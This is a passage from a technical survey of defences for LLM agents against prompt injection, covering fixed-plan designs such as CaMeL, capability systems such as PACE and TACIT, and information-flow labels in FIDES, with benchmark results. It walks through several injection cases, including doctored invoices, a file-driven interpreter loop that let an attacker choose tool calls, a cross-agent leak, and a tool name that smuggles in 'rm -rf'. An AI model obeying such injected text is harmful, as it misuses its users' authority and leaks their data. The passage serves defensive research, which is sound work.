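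Short text can still be an instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could read outside documentation as a bare list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a blog post about the paper, Willison (2025) wonders whether even that is safe. He offers the 29-character name `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which refers to `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files without asking. OpenSSH's monitor rejects a forbidden request by looking it up in a table, whereas an agent that reads free-text hints has to recognise a bad one. Hu and colleagues therefore claim no formal guarantee.

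## Fixing the plan before anything untrusted is read

In the dual-LLM pattern, the planner picks one tool call, waits for a signal that the result is ready, and then picks the next. In a stricter design, the planner writes out every call and branch before any tool runs. This design resembles control-flow integrity, a defence for compiled programs.

Non-executable memory stops a processor from running code that an attacker sends in. Attackers got around it by overwriting an address that the program was about to jump to, so that the program ran its own routines in a harmful order. Control-flow integrity, which Martín Abadi and colleagues set out in 2005, blocks these jumps. Software derives a graph of permitted paths from the program's code before the program runs, and checks inside the program halt it before any jump that the graph doesn't allow. An attacker's input can still influence which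 permitted path the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

### A program written in advance

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents. It defines a control-flow plan as a program, written in advance, that determines which tool calls the agent makes and in what order, given the values that tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always follows such a plan and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

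CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind released in 2025, works this way. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it runs. The planner gets the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python, a language models already write well, as Willison notes. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes its tool calls. To get information from untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model like any other function, and the interpreter stores the answer in a variable. CaMeL also tags each value with its sources and permitted readers and can check the tags before a tool call, but the fixed program is a separate protection that doesn't depend on them.

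For Task B, which sends a colleague a summary of three emails, the planner might write this program, in which the function names are illustrative:

```python
emails = read_emails(number=3)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails, returns=str)
send_email(to="sam@example.com", body=summary)
```

Suppose one of the emails again contains an instruction to forward private mail to an outsider.

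1. The interpreter calls the mail tool and stores the text of all three emails in `emails`.
2. It passes the text to the quarantined model, which may well obey the instruction. But the model can only return a string, which the interpreter stores in `summary`.
3. The interpreter sends that string to the address the user typed.

The planner finished its work before the first line ran, so nothing in the string can add a call to the program.

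The attacker can still corrupt the summary, just as in the dual-LLM pattern. The advantage of a whole program is that it can contain branches, which Task C needs because the agent should add a meeting to the calendar only if an email asks for one:

```python
emails = read_emails(number=3)
if ask_quarantined_model("Does any email ask for a meeting?", emails, returns=bool):
    event = ask_quarantined_model("Extract the details", emails, returns=Event)
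    create_event(event.date, event.time, event.guests)
```

Someone who writes to the user can decide whether the agent creates an event and what the event contains, but can't get the agent to call any other tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation. This fits the original idea, since a compiled program also takes different paths for different inputs.

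### Which tasks have a plan that always works

Costa and colleagues give a precise test for whether the agent needs to see any data before it can choose its actions. They describe a task $t$ by the user's request, the available tools, and a set $D$ of possible states of the data, such as all the mailboxes the user might have. For each state $d$, $[\![t]\!](d)$ is the set of action sequences that would complete the task. The task is data-independent if

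$$\bigcap_{d \in D} \big([\![t]\!](d)\big)_{|\neg \text{Query}} \neq \varnothing$$

The subscript means that only the tool calls and the final reply count, not calls to a model. The condition holds if at least one sequence of tool calls, with its reply, completes the task whatever the data are. Otherwise, the task is data-dependent.

Task A, which forwards three emails, is data-independent. A literal reading of the formula would exclude it, because the forwarded text differs between mailboxes. But Costa and colleagues put an almost identical task in this class, so they must be counting a reference to the stored emails as the same argument every time. Task B is also data-independent, as long as a quarantined model writes the summary. Tasks C and D are data-dependent.

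Costa and colleagues sorted all 97 AgentDojo tasks by hand. They published percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Application | Data-independent | Data-independent with a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 19 | 19 | 2 |
| Travel | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Slack | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 26 | 51 | 20 |

So about four fifths of the tasks have a plan that always works. That share probably overstates how often fixed plans would work elsewhere, because AgentDojo consists of short office errands. Fixing a bug, by contrast, usually means reading the code to find out what to do next.

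Tasks in the data-dependent class also vary widely in difficulty. In one travel task, the agent must book a hotel if its rating is above 4, which a program can handle with a single `if`, as in Task C. Several banking tasks resemble Task D, where the planner would have to write a branch for nearly everything to cover each instruction that the file might contain.

### The planner that wrote an interpreter

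In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL, which writes a program for the user's task before reading any untrusted data. They ran it with two models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, pairing each of the 16 tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs tool calls or file reads that should never appear in that program. If the user asks only for a summary of recent payments, the program has no reason to contain a call that sends money. A fixed plan should block the attack in all 97 pairs without further checks.

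With its policy checks off, CaMeL resisted the attack in 338 of 340 completed runs on those pairs. Both failures came from a task that asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner had written a loop with an instruction for each tool. An illustrative version might look like this:

```python
text = read_file("instructions.txt")
steps = ask_quarantined_model("List the steps in this file", text, returns=list[Step])
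for step in steps:
    if step.action == "send_money":
        send_money(step.recipient, step.amount)
    elif step.action == "update_password":
        update_password(step.value)
    # ...and so on for the other tools
```

The planner never saw the file, and the interpreter followed the program exactly. The agent kept its control-flow integrity by Peters-Gill and colleagues' definition, because the file only affected which existing branches the agent took. But those branches covered every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions and the values in them.

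Similarly, in ordinary software, a program that runs scripts can stay within its graph of permitted jumps while running a malicious script. Control-flow integrity limits an attacker only as much as that graph does, and an interpreter's graph permits almost anything. The planner had still found a reasonable way to do what the user asked, and a narrower program would have failed on most genuine files.

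With CaMeL's policies enabled, none of the attacks succeeded in the completed runs. The fixed plan was no longer providing any protection by then, so the protection came from checks on where the values originated.

### What the planner must know beforehand

An ordinary agent can call a tool, look at the result and work out how to use it. A planner that writes the whole program first has to know what the result will look like. If a tool returns a list of records, the program must already contain the right field names. The tool descriptions in AgentDojo and in AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, don't specify output formats, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added them by hand. They consider this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. That seems fair for a company's own tools, but less so for an agent that connects to whatever services its user has.

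Knowing the format of a reply in advance doesn't help a program handle unexpected content. Most of the failed tasks in their tests failed because the program committed to a plan too early. Sometimes the result of one call showed that another call was necessary, but the program had no branch for it. In other cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for a nearby machine or period. The main program then used that data as if it were correct, whereas an agent that read the reply might have noticed the substitution.

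Programs also crash. The planner can try again after seeing the error message, but the message may depend on untrusted data from the failed run, so it can carry an attacker's text back to the planner. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL retries in this way and censors the messages, without a formal guarantee that this is enough. In their own agent, Randori, the planner first tests drafts on invented bank data, with payment tools that do nothing, and writes the final program before the agent touches the real account.

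### Checking the program before it runs

A complete program can be inspected before it runs. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, does this with a model checker, which searches every possible execution of a system for one that breaks a rule.

1. It turns the planner's program into a finite set of states, one for each point in the program, with arrows to the states that could come next. A loop becomes a free choice between going round again and leaving.
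2. It labels each state with the tool that the program calls there, the tools already called, and whether each argument could have come from an untrusted source.
3. The model checker tests the rules. One rule is $\mathbf{AG}(\text{call send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted}))$. The letters $\mathbf{AG}$ mean "in every state on every path", so no execution may send money if the recipient or the amount could be untrusted.
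4. If a rule fails, the checker produces an execution that breaks it. CaMeLoT puts this into plain language and asks the planner for a corrected program.

The payment rule would reject the interpreter loop before the agent opened the file. It would also reject any program that used details from that file to pay a genuine bill.

Rules can also cover the order of events. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, including one that requires every incident ticket it opens to be eventually resolved or passed on. For each rule, they wrote a program that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL, which checks each tool call separately, caught one. They chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT can do rather than how often it would matter.

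On the ordinary AgentDojo tasks, CaMeLoT could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies on the sources of values. The two systems agreed on whether to allow or block in 59 of the 75 cases where at least one of them completed the task or both blocked it. Most disagreements involved facts known only when the program runs, such as who can read a particular document. The checker also ignores the conditions on branches and loops, so it sometimes rejects a program because of an execution that could never happen.

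### When one agent instructs another

Many systems have a main agent that delegates work to specialised agents. Giving each agent its own fixed plan doesn't protect the system as a whole. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system from three CaMeL agents, with CaMeL's policies turned off. A main agent gave orders to a database agent and to a notification agent, which could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One database entry contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

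That entry never reached the database agent's planner or the main agent's. But the main agent's program pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, after the words "Send this summary to Julie via Slack". The notification agent treated the whole message as the user's request, so its planner treated the attacker's words as trusted and wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the data out.

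Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that in any hierarchy of two or more such agents where at least one tool returns untrusted text, some user request will let that text shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that agents can pass on what their tools return, which is usually why people connect them.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. The receiving planner reads an instruction in plain language, while anything from a tool travels separately as variables that the planner can name but not read. The interpreter refuses to send an instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a version of AgentDojo rebuilt for several agents, the average attack success rate over five models was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and zero with multi-CaMeL. The proof is better evidence than these percentages, because the tests used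 AgentDojo's standard attacks, all of which GPT-5.5 resisted with no defence.

The extra restriction reduces task completion only slightly once the agents use fixed plans. On AssetOpsBench, the completion rate was on average 21.6 percentage points lower with separate CaMeL agents than with undefended ones, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the first drop averaged 13.4 points and the second averaged 0.85 points.

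### Remembering earlier requests

A similar problem arises when an agent stores a hostile invoice on Monday and has to pay it on Tuesday. If the planner reads the stored text, it reads untrusted content before the plan is fixed. But if it can't see the records at all, it can't detect that there is an invoice to pay.

Girrens and Wang's SPA system shows the planner a description of each stored result but not the result itself. Given a description of an invoice from a certain supplier, for example, the planner can write a plan that fetches and pays it. The interpreter retrieves the contents, along with a label recording how far to trust them, only when the plan runs. The defense depends on keeping the attacker's words out of the description. SPA can also hide the names and descriptions of installed tools. The planner then works with made-up tools that a later stage matches to real ones, and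 most of the failures in this mode come from the matching.

SPA calls its planner only once per request and never sends it the reason a plan failed. Girrens and Wang worry that a planner could otherwise rework an unsafe plan until it passed the checks. CaMeLoT does send its planner the details of each failure. This seems less risky than CaMeL's retries, because the feedback comes from the program and the rules before any tool has run, so it contains no untrusted text.

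Girrens and Wang extended AgentDojo with sequences of requests that build on one another. With SPA's label checks on, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on these sequences and never on the original single requests. When a later request needed a stored result that was available, the agent retrieved it 89.9% of the time. But the checks lowered the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3% on the sequences and from 53% to 29% on single requests, mainly because real work often requires using outside data in an important action. For example, the account number on an invoice is untrusted even if the invoice is genuine, so SPA blocks the payment.

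### Where the permitted paths come from

As long as nobody pastes text from an untrusted source into the request, the paths an agent can take are fixed before it reads any untrusted data, and a small, ordinary program can enforce them.

A compiled program's paths come from code that people wrote, probably tested, and ran many times. Control-flow integrity never guaranteed that this code was correct, but users had other reasons to trust it. An agent's planner writes a new program for every request, inferring what the user wants from a sentence or two of English, and the program usually runs for the first time in the user's real mailbox or bank account. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 22 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks failed under both CaMeL and CaMeLoT with no attacker present, because the program passed the checks but didn't do what the user wanted.

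CaMeLoT can check the program against a second reading of the request. A model lists what the request calls for, such as a payment that must happen or a tool that may be used only after another, and ordinary software turns the list into rules for the checker. The listed tools exactly matched the known solution for 85 of the 97 tasks. In 20 other cases with handwritten programs, the rules blocked every bad program and allowed every good one. This should catch some mistakes, but the second reading is also a model's guess, and in these tests the same model produced both readings.

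Better models will predict more accurately, as the smaller losses for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 suggest, but they can't do much about Task D because the user's request doesn't contain the information needed to narrow the plan. Even a planner that interprets the request perfectly must choose between a program that can't follow the file's instructions and one that lets the file's author decide what happens.

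## Capabilities and the problem of borrowed authority

A fixed plan limits which calls an agent makes, but every call still runs with the user's permissions. If an attacker has changed the account number on an invoice, an agent that pays it makes the planned call but uses the user's authority to send money to the attacker. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. One of the oldest remedies is the capability, an unforgeable reference that names an object and grants the right to use it.

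### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The name "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file, found that it could, and let it destroy the records.

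Hardy can't blame any particular line of code. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, so the compiler couldn't just block this. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. The compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, but no way to tell the operating system which one to use for each file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs turned out to need more than two kinds of authority. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

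### How well an injected agent fits

The doctored invoice closely resembles the Tymshare case. The customer gave the compiler a file name, without any improper instructions, and the compiler applied its own authority to it. The agent likewise applies its own authority to the attacker's account number.

Hijacked control flow fits the confused deputy model less well. The Tymshare compiler was doing its normal job when it wrote debugging output, whereas a hijacked agent takes on a new task. The customer was also entitled to give the compiler orders, while the sender of an email has no right to command the agent and contributes no authority of their own.

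The compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could give each the right authority. In an ordinary agent, one model both reads the email and chooses the next call. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that the classical fix will work on them. He recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's, a rule taken from an online exchange between Willison and another developer. Under this rule, an agent in Task C that had read a stranger's email could send the user a meeting request, as the stranger could, but couldn't edit the calendar.

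### What a capability is

Dennis and Van Horn, two researchers at MIT, introduced the word "capability" in 1966 in a design for an operating system that many people would share. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, each running process in this design has a list of capabilities. Each entry names an object, such as a region of memory, and says what the process may do with it. The process refers to the object by the entry's position in the list. It can give a copy of an entry to a process it has created, but only if it holds that entry itself.

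A later project at the University of Chicago tried to build capabilities into hardware. It kept them in registers and memory separate from ordinary data, because a program that could write a capability as data could create its own.

Unix and Windows instead normally attach an access-control list to each file, recording who may use it. A program asks for the file by name, and the operating system checks which user is running the program. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens automatically when an authorised person approaches. Any code running for that person gets the same access, no matter who told it which file to open.

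In a capability system, the Tymshare compiler would have held a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would have passed it another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have had no capability for it to pass, and typing the file's name would have had no effect.

Most agents have ambient authority. Their email tool accepts any address as a string of text, so an address in a stranger's message works as well as one the user typed.

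### What CaMeL calls a capability

CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", and its capabilities are the tags that record each value's sources and permitted readers. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the interpreter runs a policy before each tool call. The policy is a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns allow or deny, with a reason.

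Willison gives a simpler version of the earlier case of Bob's address, in which a user asks an agent to find it in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The planner might write:

```python
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email, returns=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, subject="Meeting tomorrow", body="Remember our meeting tomorrow")
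```

Suppose an attacker sent the latest email, and it contains an instruction to give the attacker's address as Bob's. The tags would look roughly like this:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | The mailbox, an outside sender | The user and the sender |
| `address` | The mailbox, an outside sender, the quarantined model | The user and the sender |
| Subject and body | The planner, working from the user's request | Anyone |

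1. The quarantined model obeys the instruction and returns the attacker's address. The format is correct, so the interpreter stores it in `address`.
2. The program calls `send_email`, and the interpreter hands the arguments and tags to the policy.
3. The policy allows only trusted recipients. It finds an outside sender among the sources of `address` and refuses the call. The interpreter can then ask the user to approve the address.

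Like SPA's checks on genuine invoices, the policy would stop the call even if Bob had written the email and the address were correct, unless that address was already on the user's trusted list.

The list of readers protects secrets. If the message contained a confidential contract, a policy could refuse to send it to anyone not on the contract's list, even if the user had typed the address.

According to results cited by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack using OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

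### Whether the name fits

Unlike classical capabilities, CaMeL's tags do not give their holder a right. The program can call `send_email` by name whatever values it holds, and the policy uses the tags to decide whether the call goes through. In Miller and colleagues' terms, the program has ambient authority with a check at each use. The list of readers is closer to an access-control list, since it belongs to the data and names who may have it.

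In Dennis and Van Horn's design, one process can choose to give another a capability, which lets the second process do something new. A program can't pass on CaMeL's tags this way. The interpreter automatically copies them to everything computed from a tagged value, and the copies give nobody any new powers.

The tags are more resistant to forgery because only the interpreter writes them, so an attacker's email can't change its own tag. However, the planner can write any address into its program, and Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL treats such constants as trusted. In a capability system, by contrast, a program can't obtain a right to something just by naming it.

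CaMeL's designers call its tags "capabilities", but the tags are information-flow labels. Garby and colleagues formalise them that way, with one part for sources and another for readers. The difference appears when values combine. A program with no capabilities can do nothing, and each one it gains lets it do more. In CaMeL, a value with no untrusted sources and no limit on readers can go anywhere, and each further source or restriction can only narrow where it may go. There is still a reasonable case for the name, because an address with a clean tag both names a destination and satisfies the policy, so the address and tag together work a little like a capability to write to that person.

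The choice of word matters because labels and capabilities fail in different cases. Suppose the planner misunderstands a request and writes a program that deletes the user's files. A policy that checks only sources would allow the deletion, because every argument comes from the trusted planner. A capability system could stop the program by never giving it the right to delete. But a program with one capability to read a secret and another to send email can email the secret, a leak that labels are designed to catch.

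### Rights taken from the user's request

*PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a guard that grants rights for one request at a time. Ordinary software turns the user's authenticated request into a capability with limits on purpose, resource, arguments, budget, time and delegation. If the user asks to pay this month's rent, the capability might allow one payment to the landlord's account, up to a fixed sum, until the end of the day. Text from a model or a tool can't create or widen a capability.

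Just before each tool call, the guard freezes the arguments and uses a description of the tool to work out what the call would do. It then checks nine conditions, including whether a capability covers every effect and whether enough of the budget remains. A separate check looks for recorded paths from secret or untrusted data to a dangerous action, and can block the call.

PACE's capabilities grant rights over named things, so they are closer to classical capabilities than CaMeL's tags are. But the model proposes an ordinary call without selecting a capability, and the guard looks for one that covers the call. The agent therefore still has ambient authority within the limits of the request.

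Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks. The table gives their AgentDojo results, with the attack success rate for whichever group of attacks worked best.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, PACE | Utility, undefended | Utility, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0% | 62.6% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |

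Their comparison with CaMeL is less convincing. When they ran CaMeL, the most effective group of attacks succeeded 28% of the time with DeepSeek and 36% with GPT-5.6 Luna, while other researchers have found almost no successful attacks on it. The set-up or the scoring probably differs.

Li and colleagues tested the parts of PACE separately by running 1,167 cases on the Qwen model with different parts switched on. The capability and effect checks alone cut AgentDojo attack success from 37.4% to zero and lowered utility from 76.8% to 64.6%. The path check alone also stopped every attack, but utility fell to 13.6%. On some tasks from AgentDyn, a harder benchmark, the complete system halved utility, from 66.7% to 33.3%. On the full AgentDyn benchmark, utility fell by less than three percentage points, so the loss depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

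An adaptive search on 30 AgentDojo cases broke the undefended agent in 21 and PACE in none. All 30 attacks aimed at something the user's request didn't authorize, so the test leaves out attackers who misuse what the request allows. The tested version can also release a call that the path check has blocked if the capability check approves it, so the paper's guarantee about blocked paths doesn't cover every call in the experiments.

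### Rights that a compiler can check

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, come closer still to the classical design. In their system, TACIT, the agent acts by writing short programs in Scala 3, a programming language with an experimental feature for tracking capabilities. Capabilities are values that a program can pass around, and the type of any other value lists the capabilities it can use. The compiler checks those types before the program runs. To read a file, for example, a program first opens a directory:

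```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  fs.access("report.txt").read()
}
```

Inside the braces, `fs` is a capability for that directory. The compiler rejects any program that tries to save `fs` for later, and an attempt to read outside the directory fails when the program runs. TACIT handles network hosts and shell commands the same way.

Secret files arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`. A program can process the contents only with a function that holds no capabilities, and which therefore can't write to a file or send a message:

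```scala
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)             // accepted
secret.map(text => { file.write(text); text })   // rejected
```

The result is wrapped again. If the program prints it, the user sees the text, but the agent's model gets only asterisks. A separate, trusted model can summarise a secret document, and the summary stays wrapped. TACIT thus prevents the leak that ordinary capabilities would allow when a program can both read secrets and send messages.

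*LACUNA* (2026) uses the same Scala feature in programs that contain holes for a model to fill with code. The model's code can call a tool only if the surrounding program makes the tool's capability available at that point. In Task B, a programmer could withhold the email tool's capability from the code that summarises the messages.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project containing API keys and other secrets. They ran 131 trials on each of two models, 120 with injected instructions and 11 in which the user asked for the secrets directly or under false pretences. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets twice and MiniMax M2.5 leaked them 11 times. Sonnet resisted all 120 injections without the wrapper, so for that model it made a difference only when the user was the attacker.

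Writing Scala didn't make the agents much worse at their work. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models did between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points better than with ordinary tool calls, perhaps because compiler errors helped them correct mistakes. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tool calls.

The team also ran TACIT on AgentDojo with two older models. Only one of 1,926 attacks counted as successful, and in that case the agent had only quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's recommendation. With one of the models, o4-mini, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four applications, including 53% against 81% in the office workspace, although Odersky and colleagues describe its utility as comparable to CaMeL's. They didn't report a run without a defense, so it's hard to tell how many attacks the models would have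 resisted anyway.

The compiler checks which capabilities a program uses but not whether it uses them wisely. Odersky and colleagues argue that any injection that does real harm must either leak private data or trigger a capability the agent wasn't given. The doctored invoice seems to be a counterexample, because a program that pays the attacker will compile if the agent has the capability to make payments and the payment tool accepts any account number.

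### What existing tools allow

Developers can get some of the benefits by wrapping the tools they already have. A wrapper can limit an agent to one directory or withdraw access when a job ends. Miller and colleagues describe an old way to revoke a capability by handing out a go-between that forwards requests and can be switched off later. This would work for an agent's tools too. TACIT's shared library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each set of customer-service tools needed a few hundred more. A main agent could also give a sub-agent some of its own capabilities and no others, though Odersky and colleagues haven't tested this.

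A capability joins the name of a thing to the right to use it, which would have protected Tymshare's billing file. Agents would need different tools to get this protection, because payment and email tools accept names as plain text. A bank could issue a capability for each payee the user approves and make its payment tool accept only those capabilities. In Task D, the agent could then use the bill to choose among approved payees, but an account number printed on the bill would not authorize a payment. The agent could pay a genuine bill from the landlord, which a CaMeL policy requiring a trusted source for the payee would block. The user would have to approve a new supplier before the agent could pay it, and an attacker might still get the agent to pay the landlord twice.

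Classical capability systems also relied on programs to use each capability for its proper purpose. The Tymshare compiler's code would never have mixed up the statistics file and the debugging file once it had a capability for each. But if a model holds two capabilities while reading a stranger's text, the text can lead it to use the wrong one. Developers therefore have to give such a model very few capabilities, or keep the capabilities in a planner that never reads the text.

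## Taint tracking and information-flow labels

A capability controls what an agent may do, but an account number on an invoice is plain text that doesn't show who wrote it. A label adds that information. CaMeL and SPA already use labels. Their planner writes a program in advance, so an interpreter can track which variable feeds which tool call. An ordinary agent keeps everything it has read in one context, where labels can still work, but less precisely.

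Taint tracking marks untrusted data and carries the mark to whatever a program computes from it. A website can use it to detect text typed by a customer before it enters a database command. Information-flow control adds rules about where data with each label may go, and it applies to secrets as well as untrusted text. In its full form, it also covers what an observer can learn from the branch a program took, which taint tracking misses. *Certification of programs for secure information flow* describes a check, simple enough for a compiler to run, that can prove a program's public results don't depend on its secret inputs, whereas a taint tracker only follows the data in one run.

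### Denning's lattice

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) set out the mathematics that most of these systems use. The model has a set of security classes, a relation $A \rightarrow B$ meaning that information in class $A$ may flow into class $B$, and an operation that combines two classes. Denning's example system has medical, financial and criminal records. A report that draws on medical and financial records may go only into a file cleared for both.

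The operation that combines two classes, called the join, gives the least restrictive class into which both may flow. If a program computes `c = a + b`, the join of the classes of `a` and `b` must be allowed to flow into the class of `c`.

Permitted flows must also be transitive. If a program may copy `a` to `b` and then `b` to `c`, it must also be allowed to copy `a` directly to `c`. Otherwise, it could use two permitted flows to produce a forbidden one. With transitivity, a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is secure by itself, so a monitor can check them one at a time.

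Costa and colleagues give a small worked example. Suppose users A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read a text that draws on both, so the join is the overlap of the two lists:

$$\{A,B,C\} \cap \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}$$

For integrity, the sets list the people who could have written each document, and the join is a union:

$$\{A,B,C\} \cup \{B,C,D\} = \{A,B,C,D\}$$

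Any of the four could have written part of the combined text. Combining data therefore leaves fewer permitted readers and more possible authors.

### Biba's rules for integrity

Denning's examples are about keeping secrets. In 1977 Biba, at the MITRE Corporation, worked out similar rules for preventing sabotage. One of his examples is a database of transport routes that many programs use routinely and the military needs in an emergency. Everyone may read it, but very few people should be able to change it.

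Secrecy and integrity need separate labels. Ray (2018) notes in a computer security lecture that using one label for both imposes conflicting rules, which together allow no information to flow between classes.

Biba's rules differ in what happens when a program reads something less trustworthy than itself:

- Under strict integrity, the program may not read it.
- Under the low-water mark rule, the program may read it, but its own integrity level drops to match. It can then modify only things at that level or below.
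- Under the ring rule, the program may read it and keep its level.

According to slides from Purdue University, the ring rule is based on trusting a program to process its inputs correctly, while the other two rules allow for the possibility that bad input contaminates it.

An undefended agent in effect follows the ring rule, because it keeps all its permissions after reading a stranger's email. The planner in a dual-LLM system follows something like strict integrity. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, mostly follows the low-water mark rule.

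### How FIDES works

FIDES gives every message, tool result and tool call a label with two parts, one for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality, such as a list of permitted readers. It uses them as follows:

1. The system message and the user's request normally start as trusted and public.
2. A wrapper around each tool labels the result. It can label separate fields, so an email's timestamp may be trusted while its body is not.
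3. The program keeps a label for the whole context, which is the join of the labels of everything in it.
4. When the model produces a tool call, the call gets the context's label, because the model may have used anything it read.
5. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, checks the labels before the tool runs.
6. The tool's result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and whatever data the tool read. The loop then continues.

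One basic policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. A second allows data to be sent only if every recipient, such as each member of a group chat, is permitted to read it. The second policy can't prevent a hijacking, but it limits the damage, because a hijacked agent can send data only to people already permitted to read it.

With only these rules, reading a single email would make the context untrusted and block any later payment. FIDES therefore borrows variables from the dual-LLM pattern, but it hides a result only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can directly read a result from a trusted, public source. Once the context is untrusted, hiding more untrusted text wouldn't restore the label, so FIDES shows that text.

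The planner can also have a quarantined model process a hidden value, or it can read the variable directly and take on the more restrictive label. A policy can make an exception for tightly constrained answers, such as yes or no.

### Task A with and without hiding

In Task A, the user asks the agent to forward the latest three emails to a colleague.

| Step | Without hiding | With hiding |
|---|---|---|
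| The user makes the request | The context is trusted | The context is trusted |
| The agent fetches the emails | Their text makes the context untrusted | Their text goes into a variable and the context stays trusted |
| The planner calls the email tool | The whole call is untrusted | The call and the address are trusted, but the body is untrusted |
| The policy engine checks the call | It refuses the call | It allows the call if the policy accepts an untrusted body |

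Without hiding, the policy engine blocks the call even if all three emails are harmless. With hiding, the result depends on the developer's policy for arguments. The basic policy for consequential actions would still block the call, because the message body is an untrusted argument. Costa and colleagues suggest a finer rule for messages, which requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted body.

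Confidentiality is also a concern, because the colleague may not be permitted to read the emails. In the experiment, the policy for sending email allowed the message anyway if the call came from a trusted context, on the assumption that the user had intended it.

### What happened on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues ran the experiment on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. They compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, an agent that hid all untrusted results and couldn't open them, and Tool Filter, a defence in which the model starts by keeping only the tools it predicts it will need. The attack was a version of AgentDojo's fake user message, written by an attacker who knows which tools the agent has.

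With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES, 20 against Tool Filter and none against the agent that couldn't open its variables. FIDES failed in those cases because its planner could open a variable and follow the text inside. With policy checks on, no injections succeeded against any of the agents. AgentDojo's own scoring still counted a few as successful, including calls that the policy engine had blocked and a calendar entry with no guests.

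The zero result is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but real developers don't have a list of the fields attackers will use. Their payment policy also checked only the label of the call, not the labels of its arguments. Suppose a quarantined model extracts an attacker's account number from a doctored invoice, and the planner passes it to the payment tool in a variable. The call comes from a trusted context, so this policy would allow the payment. The basic policy, like SPA's checks, would block it but would also block payments for genuine invoices.

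The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents completed with no attack under way.

| Application | GPT-4o, no defence | GPT-4o, checks only | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, no defence | o1, checks only | o1, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
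| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

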